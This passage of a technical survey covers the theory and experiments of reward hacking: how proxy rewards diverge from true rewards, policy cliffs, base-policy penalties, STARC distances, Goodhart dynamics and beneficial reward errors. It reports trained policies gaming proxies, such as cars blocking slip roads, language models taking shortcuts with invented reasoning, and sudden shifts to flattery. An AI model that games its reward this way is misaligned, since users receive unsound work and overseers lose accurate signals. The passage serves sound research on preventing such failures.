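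To use the bound, a designer has to know the largest error anywhere, including in situations nobody has thought of. For the faulty checker, ε is 1, because a wrong answer that should earn 0 earns 1. The bound then allows a loss of 2 on each question, although a model can lose at most 1. Laidlaw and colleagues object that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, since potential shaping may change individual rewards by thousands without reversing any rankings.

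### Small changes, different behaviour

A small change in the reward changes the best achievable value only slightly, but it can change the best policy completely. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that this happens when several actions tie for best. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct final answer, whether it works the problem out or takes a shortcut and invents an explanation afterwards. Adding a bonus of 0.001 for brevity would raise the best value by only 0.001, but it could make the shortcut the only best policy.

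To prove this in general, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a small amount δ and works backwards to a reward function that would produce the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)δ, so the change can be as small as we like. If the original policy chose evenly among m tied actions, a fraction (m − 1)/m of its probability moves to the raised action, however small δ is. The policy does not jump when each state has a single best action and still does after any small change to the reward.

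A jump to a different policy loses almost no reward under either of the two nearly equal reward functions. The loss becomes large if the true reward distinguishes between actions that the proxy scores equally. In the shortcut example, a user who needs sound reasoning may lose a great deal. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the proxy was already far from what that user wanted before anyone added the bonus.

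Xu also proves that rewarding randomness in the policy, measured by the entropy of its action probabilities, removes the jumps. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward, the brevity bonus would raise the shortcut's probability only from 50% to 50.25%, but the policy still sometimes chooses inferior actions. Xu interprets several known failures of language models, including sudden shifts to flattery, as such jumps. The theorem makes this possible, but it concerns exactly optimal policies, which real training seldom reaches.

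*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports experiments comparing methods that update a reward after each new batch of preferences. With several of these methods, performance fluctuated or got worse as more preferences came in, because small changes in the reward led to very different policies.

### Ignoring small reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing their own definition by counting a reversal only if the two policies' true values differ by more than some tolerance. With three actions and a true reward of (0, 1, 2), this separates proxies that the strict definition treats alike:

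| Proxy | Reversals cost up to | Loss at the proxy's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.01, 2) | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

A tolerance of 0.1 would accept the first proxy and reject the other two. It would reject (0, 0, 1) even though that proxy's best policy is also best under the true reward, because training might stop at a different policy.

The designer has to choose the tolerance and know the true values well enough to apply it. Skalse and colleagues also mention a probabilistic version, which would count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order and would require an assumption about which policies are likely to come up in training. They leave both ideas to future work.

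### Comparison with a policy already in use

Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy against a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true value than the base policy. By this definition, (2, 1, 0) isn't a proxy for (0, 1, 2). If the base policy picks each action a third of the time, (0, 0, 1) has a correlation of 0.87 with the true reward and is not hackable in this sense.

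They tested the definition in five environments. In one, a few self-driving cars help to regulate motorway traffic. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards are correlated in normal traffic, but a policy trained on speed learned to block the slip roads, so that cars on the motorway could drive fast while the rest waited indefinitely. The other environments were a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, insulin dosing with a proxy that prioritised the cost of treatment, a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot, for which a larger reward model served as the true reward.

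All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on each of them alone made things worse. The table gives true rewards, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
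| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty in the fourth column discourages the policy from visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. It comes from a lower bound on the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here r is the correlation, and each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the visit frequencies have moved. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

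The more familiar KL penalty, used for language models, compares action probabilities instead of visit counts. This choice makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but it can matter a lot over many steps. For example, slightly lower insulin doses can eventually take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. In the insulin and pandemic tests, penalties on action probabilities brought essentially no improvement over the base policy.

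The experiments somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Their theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r, which has to be estimated from some true rewards for the base policy's behaviour. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. A poor base policy also sets a low standard. If the base policy crashes a car every day, a proxy whose best policy crashes every week does not count as hackable.

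*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that this method trains against one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation. The paper's alternative, which trains the policy for the worst reward that the correlation allows, had better worst-case returns in several environments.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that repairs a proxy reward using simulated judges' comparisons between runs of a base policy and runs of the policy trained on the proxy. The method mostly lowered rewards that the proxy had set too high. In four of the same environments, the repaired rewards produced better policies than both the base policy and those from penalties alone. Correcting the rewards for a few transitions can restore nearly optimal behaviour, so the number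 of wrong rewards poorly predicts the damage they do.

### A distance between rankings

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) measures how far apart two reward functions' rankings of all policies are, without using the base policy. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't measure this, because a tiny reward and its negative differ very little but rank policies in opposite orders.

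A STARC distance therefore standardises both rewards before comparing them:

1. Remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution over next states. One way is to pick any fixed policy and calculate its value V in each state. Then replace each reward with the average of R − V(current state) + γV(next state).
2. Divide the result by its size, which removes differences in scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

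For a single choice among three actions, the first step can subtract the average reward. The proxy (0, 0, 1) becomes (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67), and dividing by its length gives (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). The same steps turn the true reward (0, 1, 2) into (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The distance between the two normalized rewards is 0.52. By the same measure, the proxy (0, 1.01, 2) is 0.006 from the true reward, and (2, 1, 0) is 2 from it.

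The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. If the proxy ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing the first loses at most U · d · (range of true values), where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least L · d · (range of true values), where L is another constant. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that gives both bounds agrees with this one up to constant factors.

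Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the STARC distance between two rewards had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from following the wrong reward's best policy, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the distance had to be estimated from samples, and a shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 when it should have been at 0. The estimates for a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negative of the true reward were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The four rewards were in the right order, but a designer could not have used the estimate of 0.90 to show that the shaped copy was safe.

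Calculating the distance requires at least samples of the true reward and of the environment's transitions. A small distance in one environment gives no assurance about another with different transitions. Because the guarantee covers the worst pair of policies, it may depend on policies that training would never produce.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related measure, the angle between two rewards after projecting both onto the directions in which visit counts can vary. For the three proxies above, the angles are 0.3°, 30° and 180°. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

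Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the shape, the true reward rises at first. When the path hits a side, it has to turn and run along that side. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

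In the triangle of three actions, let the true reward be (0, 1, 2) and the proxy (0, 1.2, 1), which are about 39° apart. Training starts with equal probabilities:

| Point on the path | Low, middle, high | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Reaching the side | 0, 0.55, 0.45 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| End | 0, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

Until the path reaches the side, training mainly removes the low action, which is bad under both rewards. After that, training can only replace the high action with the middle one, and the true value falls back to its starting level.

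In random grid worlds, trees and other small environments, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) found that optimizing a proxy reward first raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Drops were less common when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small.

A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can also use this bound to decide when to stop training. Training is safe as long as the proxy gain per unit of movement in visit counts is at least sin θ times the gain available in the steepest direction. Along the side of the triangle, the ratio of these two gains drops from 1 to about 0.16. A designer who assumed 39° would require a ratio of at least 0.63 and stop at the side, where the true value peaks. One who wrongly assumed 5° would require only 0.09 and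 continue to the end.

Stopping early can also lose reward. If the true reward had been (0, 2, 1), which is only 21° from the proxy, the true value would have been 1.55 at the side and 2 at the end. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where a drop must be avoided.

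### Errors that help

All these measures treat disagreement with the true reward as harmful, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors speed up learning. They study policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, which makes an output more likely if its reward is above the current average. The increase is also proportional to the output's current probability, so a common, mediocre output can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

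In one of their examples, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Suppose a model produces these with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.79. The average reward is then −0.62, which puts the best output 1.62 above average and the mediocre one 1.42 above. Multiplying by their probabilities gives a push of about 0.016 towards the best output and 0.28 towards the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre output almost every time, and learning nearly stops because its outputs vary so little. The rarer the best output is at the start, the longer the model takes to learn to produce it, with no upper limit.

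If the proxy also wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, that output falls slightly below the average and only the best one is reinforced. With a single bad output, this helpful proxy is about 55° from the true reward, further than the proxy that sent training to the wrong corner of the triangle, which is 39° away. An angle or a STARC distance doesn't show which proxy helps, because neither depends on where training starts or how it proceeds.

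Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong reward for an output that the model almost never gives. A wrong reward that is below the average at the start of training also generally has little effect, unless the output is actually the best one. But an error can do harm without changing which output ranks best. For example, training can stall on a common, bad output if it gets a mediocre reward.

Shang and colleagues used these findings to improve the usual accuracy score for reward models by leaving out errors that are probably harmless. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new score was usually better than plain accuracy at predicting which reward model would give the best results, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

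They also tested partial credit on prompts with two requirements, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach both. In some other runs with one easy requirement, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward did not. When the two requirements were about equally hard, either reward tended to work.
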